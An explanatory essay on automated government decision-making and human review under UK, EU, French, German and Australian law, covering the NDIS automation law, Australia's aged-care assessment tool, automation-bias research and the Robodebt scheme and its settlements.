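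Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and requires anyone applying that test to consider how far profiling led to the decision. But Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring whether certain kinds of case have meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to stop an agency from presenting a clerk's click as a review, or to exempt a system from the safeguards regardless of what its staff do.

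The Act is more lenient towards the police and the intelligence services. Police forces can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody uses that opportunity.

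### Australia: the computer's output as the official's decision

Australian statutes mostly address the problem in *Pintarich*, where the court held that there was no decision because no official had reached a conclusion. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each result as the department head's own decision. Lawyers call this a deeming provision. It gives the claimant a decision to appeal and stops the agency from disowning the output. It does not guarantee that the output is correct, or settle how a program could exercise a discretion that Parliament gave to a person.

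A new law for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability, is meant to answer that question. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government introduced the bill in May, mainly to slow the growth of spending and reduce fraud. Parliament passed it on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day. Automation is among the changes already in effect, according to the scheme's website (NDIS, 2026).

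The government argued mainly that there were far too many claims for staff to process by hand, about 660,000 a day according to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). Computers already handled much of this work, and the government wanted the law to expressly authorise it. It also argued that fixed criteria would make decisions more consistent. According to Campaspe News' *Panel to probe NDIS as scheme hit with sweeping reforms*, the minister, Mark Butler, told reporters that automating basic tasks would free public servants for work where human contact matters.

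The law lets the agency's chief executive arrange in writing for a program to act under particular provisions, and it treats whatever the program does as the chief executive's own action. Of the four provisions initially listed, one concerns the content of participants' plans, where the stated purpose is to sort supports into groups. The other three concern claims, payments and maximum prices. The minister can add more provisions, but Parliament can disallow the additions.

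If a step involves discretion, judgement or being "satisfied" of something, the chief executive must first issue a standard operating procedure. The procedure lists circumstances in which the answer must always be the same, and a program must be able to establish objectively whether they exist. All other cases go to a person. In the government's example, the program could immediately approve a claim for cheap equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan.

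On this basis the government maintains that the law does not automate true discretion. That is fairly convincing for approvals, since few people would want an official to deliberate over an inexpensive item that everyone agrees they should have. It is less convincing for automated refusals, which the law also allows. Since 1 December 2026, participants and providers have had 90 days to submit a claim instead of two years, though the agency can accept a later one in exceptional circumstances. A program can count the days, but it may have no record that the claimant spent two months in hospital. The agency's procedure will determine whether an official considers this before the refusal or only after a complaint.

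On its website, the NDIS tells participants that people will continue to make decisions that are complex, discretionary or require judgement. That is the agency's intended practice, but the statute allows it to automate more, because the definition of what a program may do expressly includes exercising a discretion.

Several safeguards are also weaker than they look. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program acts lawfully, but failing to do so does not invalidate its decisions. Nor does failing to mention in a required notice that a computer made the decision. In France, by contrast, a solely algorithmic decision that omits this information has been void since 2020. Existing rights of review continue, and the courts can still find a decision unlawful on other grounds. The chief executive can also replace a wrong result and backdate the correction. But according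 to the explanatory memorandum, the chief executive cannot delegate any of the automation powers. If that includes the power to replace results, only one person can use it in a system that handles hundreds of thousands of claims a day.

The government made some concessions while the bill was before Parliament. One requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). A later change requires the agency to tell participants that a debt exists and why, and to give them 28 days to respond before it decides whether to recover the money (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*, 2026).

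Critics at the University of Technology Sydney accepted that humans do not always decide better than machines, but objected that the bill removed many of the protections that apply to human decisions (UTS, 2026). They pointed to Australia's aged-care assessments, where staff could not change the computer's results. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that in October the Ombudsman found that system unreasonable, partly because assessors could not correct results they considered clinically inappropriate. A private member's bill introduced in September would generally stop federal agencies from automating discretionary judgements (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

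### A late-filing penalty under three laws

Suppose an electrician must send an annual return to a licensing authority by 31 March. She files it 20 days late because she was in hospital. The statute imposes a fixed penalty on anyone more than 14 days late, but the authority "may" waive it in cases of hardship. A computer compares the filing date with the deadline and issues the penalty.

In Germany, a computer may issue the penalty if a legal provision permits automation, because the authority has no choice to make once the deadline has passed. This assumes that the penalty is an ordinary administrative act and not a fine for an offence. The waiver is discretionary, so an official has to decide on it. This division works if the waiver is a separate decision. If the statute instead required the authority to consider hardship when deciding whether to impose a penalty at all, an official would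 have to make the whole decision. If the authority "must" waive the penalty in cases of hardship, it has no discretion and probably no margin of assessment, so section 35a might allow a computer to decide both the penalty and the waiver.

French law would let an algorithm decide both the penalty and the waiver, provided the authority had defined hardship in advance, for example as an income below a certain level. The notice would have to disclose the algorithm's role. But the electrician filed late because she was in hospital. That information is health data, and an algorithm that processes health data cannot be the sole basis of the decision, so a person would have to consider her explanation. If the algorithm used only her income, it could refuse the waiver regardless of the hospital stay, and she would have to ask the administration to reconsider.

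In the UK, data protection law would also let a computer decide both, with the Article 22C safeguards available afterwards. If the program used her hospital records, the stricter conditions of Article 22B would apply.

British administrative law may still require a person to make the decision. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a tax tribunal held that a late-filing penalty was invalid because the statute required an officer to impose it and a computer had done so. Parliament responded in the Finance Act 2020 by allowing the tax authority, with retrospective effect, to use computers for certain tasks that statutes assign to officers. That Act would not cover the electrician's licensing authority, which would need its own statute. British courts also do not let a public body with a discretion apply a policy so rigidly that it refuses to listen to someone with something new to say. A program that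 rejects every waiver request outside a fixed list would probably break that rule.

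## What counts as human review, and whether it works

In the electrician's case, an official could read her explanation before the licensing authority imposes the penalty, or a computer could impose it and an official could reconsider it if she complains. Agencies tend to describe both arrangements as having a "human in the loop", but the GDPR treats them as different safeguards.

### Before the decision and after it

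If a human is meaningfully involved before the authority decides, Article 22 does not apply. The authority then needs no law authorising automation, and the electrician has only the ordinary rights of appeal under national law. If no human is meaningfully involved, the authority needs one of the article's exceptions, and the electrician can demand a human review afterwards.

An agency that can point to a person at the earlier stage therefore escapes both obligations. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that this encourages agencies to add a superficial human step to get around the law.

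Review after the decision has other weaknesses. Green points out that it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and many of them lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review. It can also be slow, and people still have to pay rent while they wait. Its main advantage is that the reviewer can hear from the person concerned, whereas an official who checks a result beforehand may see only what the system displays.

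### The criteria for meaningful involvement

The main European criteria for human review come from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, issued in 2018. They require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An agency cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, so a decision is still solely automated if an official routinely applies computer-generated profiles without influencing the result. When someone asks for a review after a decision, the reviewer must also consider any new information that person provides.

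In 2020 guidance that Green quotes, the UK regulator also said that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it. The UK's new Article 22A raises the same question of what counts as human review.

Of the 41 policies on government algorithms that Green surveyed, seven require human input to be meaningful, and none defines the word precisely. In practice, someone inspecting a benefits office could check five things:

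- authority: whether the reviewer may lawfully replace the result, and whether the software accepts the change
- competence: whether the reviewer knows the benefit rules and the system's usual mistakes
- access to the evidence: whether the reviewer sees the claimant's file and reply, or only a score
- time: how many cases the reviewer must finish in a day
- actual overrides: how often reviewers change results, and in which cases

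An office can satisfy the first four items on the list and still have reviewers who accept every automated output. Override records are the only item that shows what reviewers do, but they need careful reading, as the argument over Austria's job-seeker algorithm showed.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article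 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when the system behind it complies with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A supplier can provide a clear display and an override button, but the benefits office can still give each official 200 cases a day, because neither the 2018 guidelines nor Article 14 sets a minimum time per case. Article 14 also covers only AI systems, a term that generally excludes software that merely carries out rules people have written, whereas the GDPR is not limited to AI.

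### Australia's aged-care tool

Australia's system for assessing older people's home care needs uses written rules of this kind, and it fails the first criterion, authority. An assessor examines the person's needs and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, an algorithm then applies rules from section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 to place the person at one of eight levels of ongoing support. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category. Whether the tool is called AI makes no difference to someone whose assessor disagrees with the result, though the health department's objection to that label is fair.

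Aged care assessors lost the power to override the algorithm's results on 1 November 2025, when the new Aged Care Act took effect. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government had decided on this before the 2024–25 budget. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what purpose the assessors served if they could not override the algorithm and it did not use their written observations.

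People could ask for a review, but the reviewer had no more power over the result than the assessor. The independent MP Kate Chaney explained in a policy paper (*Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, 2026) that reviewers could only reassess the person and re-enter the information, which might take up to 90 days.

Of the 541 review requests counted in Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reviewers affirmed 92 results and varied or set aside 132, so nearly three in five decided requests led to a change. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 came from people without standing to ask. These figures are compatible with Chaney's description, because a second assessment can record different answers and so produce a different level. That can correct a first assessor's mistake about how far someone can walk, but it does not help when every answer is right and the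 rules still give a poor result, which is when a person most needs someone with authority to depart from them. Under the 2018 European guidelines, a reviewer who cannot change the decision does not provide human intervention.

Requests for review rose steeply, but few people made them. *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the Australian politician David Batt, cites 989 requests in the first five months, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if it kept up that pace, about one person in 85 requested a review.

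The department defends the tool on the grounds that funding is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently and equitably. This is a serious argument against letting assessors override the tool freely, because a sympathetic assessor could move clients up a level at the expense of equally frail people with a stricter assessor. The department also cites 22,000 live trials in 2023 and the assessments from 2024–25. According to EconoTimes, the Commonwealth Ombudsman replied in October 2026 that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so his report does not establish how often the tool is wrong. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, along with long waits and higher prices, among the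 features of the programme that too often hasten older people's decline.

The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower route for complex cases. Aged Care Insite reports that this route would let the System Governor, who administers the scheme, change a result in "extenuating circumstances". The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) quotes Chaney's objection that the route covers only "clearly incorrect" cases. The government expects it to open in January 2027, and until then assessors cannot replace a result. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

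### What reviewers do when they can disagree

Officials in Poland had the authority that Australia's assessors lack, but rarely used it. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Counsellors could change a profile, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to official figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. This figure does not measure how many profiles were wrong, but the questionnaire would have to be extremely accurate to justify so few changes.

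Automation bias may not explain such figures, since the best-known experiments on civil servants did not find it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI, says the bias can arise when people overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. It also finds that the bias varies in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

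*Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* reports three experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first study (605 people), the second (904 people) or the third (1,345 civil servants).

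The experiments are less reassuring than they sound because they tested whether people defer to machines more than to human experts. An official who follows any confident-looking prediction, whether it comes from a machine or a person, would show no automation bias by that measure, yet the claimant would lose the benefit in both cases. The participants also faced an imaginary case, without a queue of files or a manager watching their output.

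In the second study, however, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran that study shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade over time.

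The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested discrimination more directly in a study published in 2025. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The failure of oversight is not very surprising, because someone who handles applications one at a time cannot easily see a pattern that shows up only across hundreds of them, so whoever holds the statistics has to look for it.

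### The screeners who caught faulty scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be taken into care or reported again. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

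A technical fault then created a natural experiment, because some database queries wrongly returned zeros and the tool sometimes showed staff the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff decisions changed after the tool was introduced, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The tool did not significantly change racial and economic disparities at the level the paper examined.

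These staff had advantages that many reviewers lack. The tool was only one consideration in their decision. They also knew what the caller had said and could open the underlying records, so they might see a criminal conviction or earlier report even when the tool had counted it as zero. An official who sees only a name and a risk score could not have caught such an error.

The study also has limits. Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, and a score counted as faulty if it differed from what the model should have produced, whether or not it was accurate about the child. Workers may be good at noticing missing data and still be poor judges of a model that is working as intended.

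*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that professional background also matters. It compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets switched much less often than the public. They responded to how confident the advice was, not to whether it came from a machine. Switching less is not always better, because the advice is sometimes right. Citing earlier research, the study also argues that the designs that best reduce automation bias make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. A benefits office could apply this by making reviewers read the file and record their own view before they see the score.

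### What happens to 11,400 flags

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 2,000 (2%) are wrong. A model flags 80% of the wrong claims, which is 1,600, and 10% of the 98,000 correct ones, which is 9,800. Reviewers receive 11,400 flagged claims, and only about 14% of the flags are right. Most of the people flagged have done nothing wrong, even though the model catches most of the wrong claims, because correct claims are so much more common.

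If a reviewer upholds a flag, the agency refuses the claim. Deferential reviewers spend 6 minutes on each case and uphold 95% of flags whatever the file contains. Careful reviewers spend 60 minutes and reach the right answer 90% of the time. The percentages are assumptions chosen to make the comparison concrete.

| | Deferential, 6 minutes a case | Careful, 60 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims refused | 9,310 | 980 |
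| Correct claims cleared | 490 | 8,820 |
| Wrong claims refused | 1,520 | 1,440 |
| Wrong claims let through | 80 | 160 |
| Share of flags overridden | 5% | 79% |
| Staff hours | 1,140 | 11,400 |

Both groups miss the 400 wrong claims that the model never flagged. At 1,600 working hours a year, the deferential reviews require less than one full-time employee, while the careful ones require about seven. The additional 10,260 hours save 8,330 people from a wrongful refusal, which is about an hour and a quarter of staff time per person. That is little compared with what a family loses when it is refused a benefit, but the agency has to pay for the extra hours and doesn't bear the family's loss.

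The agency could instead keep the quick reviews and rely on complaints. If one in ten of the 9,310 people it wrongly refused asked for reconsideration, and a careful official spent an hour on each case and got every one right, this would add 931 hours of work. The quick reviews and reconsiderations together would take less than a fifth of the time needed to review everyone's case carefully. But 8,379 people would have lost money they were entitled to. An agency short of staff has a strong incentive to choose this arrangement and call it a right to human review.

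The table also helps interpret override rates. With this model, a perfect reviewer would override 86% of flags, so an override rate of 5% would be very strong evidence of rubber-stamping. But if 95% of flags were right, a perfect reviewer would override 5%. A regulator therefore can't judge the quality of review from the override rate alone, and also needs an estimate of how often the flags are right. An agency can get one by having experienced staff examine a random sample of flagged files without knowing what the first reviewer decided. It can also test reviewers by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch.

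### Whether oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt

Green argues that requiring human review can be worse than not requiring it. His first reason is that people mostly cannot do what the rules expect. They struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, so they reject accurate recommendations and accept wrong ones. In London trials of live facial recognition, for example, police judged the computer's matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but Green says they typically do so in harmful ways, such as detaining defendants whom the tool recommended for release. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

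His second point, which follows from the first, is that governments feel safe adopting a system they would otherwise have to fix or reject if they assume a person will catch its errors. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing partly because judges kept their discretion. Allegheny County likewise said its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own judgement. When something goes wrong, the frontline official who approved the result takes the blame, while the agency and the system's vendor largely escape it.

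Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved that justification through a democratic process. Green does not want to remove people from decisions or ban all government algorithms.

Green acknowledges the Allegheny study, the obvious reply to his first point, but cites other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse. The type of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find the true answer, from predictions about future behaviour, where anyone will make mistakes. Much of Green's evidence on judges concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Checking a benefit claim is mostly diagnostic,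 since a bank statement or tenancy agreement will often settle the matter. Reviewers with the documents and enough time should therefore do better than judges using risk scores, though automation bias also occurs in diagnostic work.

Another reason to involve a person, besides catching errors, is that someone who loses an income may want a hearing. But a hearing does not make a faulty model acceptable, so this reason answers only part of Green's argument.

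His second point seems stronger, particularly for risk selection. Suppose the agency in the example above improved its model so that it still caught 80% of wrong claims but flagged only 2% of correct ones. Reviewers would receive 3,560 cases instead of 11,400, and careful review would take 3,560 hours. At the same 90% accuracy, they would wrongly refuse 196 people instead of 980. Better review alone cannot achieve that. Green's proposal would require the agency to defend its 14% figure in public before sending claimants any letters, while Article 22 lets it proceed without such a test if it can show that the reviewers are meaningfully involved.

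## Robodebt: debts raised by averaging income

Careful review can correct a wrong flag, but it helps less when an agency gives its reviewers a wrong rule. Under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government applied such a rule to welfare recipients' earnings between July 2015 and November 2019. Without a proper legal basis, it told about 433,000 people that they owed it money.

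According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, the Department of Human Services devised the scheme and the social services minister proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. It started as a pilot that year and covered benefits paid since the 2010–11 financial year.

### From a tax record to a debt notice

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the government's benefits office. The tax office's wage records often cover much longer periods. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) explained how the government combined the two sets of figures.

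A computer took the income that employers had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights under review. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported to Centrelink. If the averaged income pointed to an overpayment, the person automatically received a letter asking them to confirm or update their income by a set date.

To dispute the figure, people had to explain the difference with documents such as payslips and bank statements, sometimes years old, which they often struggled to get. If they sent nothing, or not enough, the computer treated their original reports as incorrect and spread their income evenly across every fortnight of the job. It then calculated a debt and sent a demand for payment.

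This shifted the burden of proof. A creditor normally has to prove that a debt exists, but here the government relied on the recipient's failure to disprove it. Someone who had moved house, or whose former employer had closed, could end up with a debt simply because they had not answered a letter.

Staff had previously audited incomes by hand. An online platform replaced this work from September 2016, according to *Robodebt*, an account of the scheme by the Australian Greens, a political party. People could still ask the department, and then a tribunal, to review the debt. If they did not pay, the government could deduct the money from later benefits, take it from their bank accounts or intercept their tax refunds. It also used private debt collectors.

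### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a casual worker is on an employer's books for a year of 26 fortnights. She earns A$26,000 in the first 13 and then gets no more shifts. She claims a benefit for the remaining 13 and truthfully reports no income. Assume that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. These are not the real rates.

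Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 in each fortnight when she earned nothing. That income would reduce her benefit by half of A$900, or A$450.

| While she was claiming | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$600 | A$150 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

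She received A$7,800 in total and was entitled to all of it, but the government would demand three quarters of it back.

Averaging could also miss money that people owed. If the same woman had earned A$13,000 while claiming, hidden it, and earned nothing in the other half of the year, she would have owed A$5,850. The computer would have averaged her income to A$500 a fortnight and put the debt at A$2,600. The method was therefore a poor way to find overpayments, even ignoring its effect on people who had reported honestly.

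Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a welfare policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that many recipients do not work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to get a false result, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Whiteford also found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

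### Why the debts were unlawful

When Justice Murphy approved the first class action settlement in 2021, he made formal declarations, with the government's consent, about when a debt decision was invalid. They covered benefits that depended on fortnightly income, where the government had assumed that a person earned more in a fortnight than they had reported. The decision was invalid if that assumption came only from averaging tax data over a longer period, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount.

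The debts were invalid because they lacked the evidence that social security law required, and they would have been equally invalid if a clerk had averaged the same figures by hand. Averaging could have been acceptable, however, for someone whose contract showed a fixed wage throughout the year.

Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act had authorised automated decisions since 2001. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, trace the section to a bill on debt recovery, whose explanatory memorandum described computers automatically deducting debts from people's payments. But section 6A only covers decisions that the department head may make under social security law. The department head could not lawfully raise a debt on the evidence of averaged income, so a program acting in the department head's name could not do so either.

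The government could lawfully have used the mismatch between the two sets of figures as a reason to ask questions. Some people replied to the first letter with payslips, and Centrelink calculated their debts from these. Their lawyers argued that the earlier averaging tainted these debts too, but Justice Murphy thought the argument would probably fail at trial.

### Warnings from 2014 to 2017

Government lawyers had seen the problem before the scheme began. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) quotes the Royal Commission's account of what happened to their advice. The Department of Social Services set benefits policy, while the Department of Human Services paid the benefits. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at Social Services were concerned that averaging might be inconsistent with a law based on actual fortnightly income. Policy advisers warned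 at the same time that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

In February 2015 Human Services officials told the two ministers in a written briefing that, on Social Services' advice, the law would need to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the departments should develop the idea and consider the necessary legislation. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The package containing the scheme was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

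The Royal Commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal position had been reversed. Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

Some recipients appealed their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could re-examine them on their merits. By 30 May 2017 the tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions, according to Murphy. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question for everyone, so each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. The Royal Commission later recommended publishing the tribunal's important first-instance rulings on social security and making sure that senior officials see them.

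Complaints about the scheme were public by early 2017. The Royal Commission concluded that its "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" were apparent by then and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it. Instead, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, used information about welfare recipients in the media to distract from criticism. The Commission called this an abuse of his power.

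The Commonwealth Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised how Human Services had introduced the system and communicated with people, but did not find it unlawful, and ministers could cite the report in the scheme's defence. The Royal Commission found that this report was the result of deception involving the Department of Social Services. It recommended a legal duty on departments and their staff to assist the Ombudsman's investigations, and a stronger power for the Ombudsman to obtain information. Without such a duty and power, an oversight body that depends on an agency for legal advice and documents can make an unlawful system look legitimate.

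### Amato and the class action

Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. On 27 November the government consented to a declaration that its demand was invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not show that she owed the amount claimed. Because the government conceded, no judge had to decide the point after a contested hearing. The scheme ended that month, more than four years after it began.

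The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action eight days before the Amato declaration. The government announced in May 2020 that it would refund what it had collected on averaged debts, and in July that it would reduce unpaid ones to zero. By the time it settled the class action that November, it had refunded A$707.9 million.

| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts the government unlawfully asserted | at least A$1.763 billion | about 433,000 |
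| Money it recovered | about A$751 million | about 381,000 |
| First settlement, approved in 2021 | A$112 million, including legal costs | about 394,000 |
| Second settlement, approved in 2026 | up to A$475 million in compensation | about 125,000 registered |

The first settlement mainly paid interest on money the government had wrongly held. After A$8.4 million in court-approved legal costs, it came to about A$260 a person. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class got nothing, mostly because their debts were ultimately based on payslips or other records.

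The amount was small partly because the lawyers could not prove that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Justice Murphy called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that they had actually known. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

The Royal Commission, which began in August 2022, then disclosed thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal against the settlement so that they could add a claim of misfeasance in public office. To win, they would have had to show that officials knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of their actions and the likely harm. The government settled before the appeal was heard, so no court has decided whether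 any official committed this wrong. Justice Beach thought the claim was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known.

### The second settlement

Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced the new agreement in September 2025 in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, saying it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The court approved it on 23 June 2026. Besides the A$475 million in compensation, the government will pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

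People whose money the government took for an invalid debt can generally choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they paid, can get A$1,000 if they show the false debt caused them a loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which requires evidence but allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for certain other non-economic loss.

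The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Under the new settlement, someone close to a person who died can claim if the debt materially contributed to the death and the claimant developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

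About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS. The court awarded A$35 million to the company that helped fund the appeal, which leaves an average of about A$3,500 for each person registered. The company has since appealed over its share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Any compensation money left over goes back to the government.

The need to register also limits who benefits. The number of people who registered is less than a third of the number who received unlawful debts. One class member objected that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, since the first settlement had not required it.

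Services Australia expects fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October 2026). Under normal rules, the compensation could have reduced some recipients' benefits, so Parliament passed a law in September to prevent this (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)).

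Information Age reports the lawyers' estimate that the two class actions had won or refunded more than A$2.4 billion for victims. This appears to include debts that the government cancelled before anyone paid them. The scheme was meant to save money, but the government promised to return the A$751 million it had collected, and the two settlements cost it up to A$660 million more.

### Would Article 22 have stopped it?

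Australia has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. After the Royal Commission reported, digital rights advocates argued for a rule closer to it, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. The EU's AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because the scheme applied a simple written rule, but Article 22 is not limited to AI.

When a recipient did not reply to the first letter, the computer estimated their income, calculated the debt and sent the notice. A debt to the state has legal effects, so these decisions meet all three conditions of Article 22(1). The government would have needed an exception, such as a law authorising the automation, and section 6A is the obvious candidate.

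Section 6A contains no safeguards. Other parts of the same Act let people ask for a review by an official and appeal to a tribunal, and a court might accept that as enough to satisfy the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. But the SCHUFA judgment also requires the authorising law to provide for sound statistical methods and measures against error. Averaging irregular wages is not a sound way to estimate fortnightly income, and nothing in section 6A would have prevented it. If the EU's rules had applied, a data protection authority could therefore have objected to the scheme in its first month.

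A human check might also have prevented many of the debts. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". An official who opened the casual worker's file would have seen that she claimed the benefit just after her shifts stopped, and could have phoned her employer. An hour on each of the 433,000 people would have taken about 270 working years, or roughly 60 full-time staff over the life of the scheme. That seems affordable when the average debt was about A$4,100, though obtaining old employment records would often have taken longer.

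Review by an official might not have prevented the debts, because the official would have worked for the same department. If managers had told staff to treat averaged tax data as proof, a conscientious official could have spent an hour on the file and still demanded A$5,850. Article 22 would not have applied, because a person had considered the case, but the debt would still have been unlawful. The right might even have helped the government defend the scheme by letting it point to the officials who signed each notice.

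People who appealed to the tribunal got a good human review. Its members had the authority to cancel a debt, looked at the evidence and repeatedly rejected averaging, but the government still used it on everyone else. Many recipients did not have the records or the confidence to appeal. The right to contest a decision under Article 22(3) also works one person at a time.

A government willing to leave averaging out of a Cabinet proposal probably would not have described it accurately to a data protection authority either. But the authority, unlike the Ombudsman, would at least have had the power to order the department to stop.

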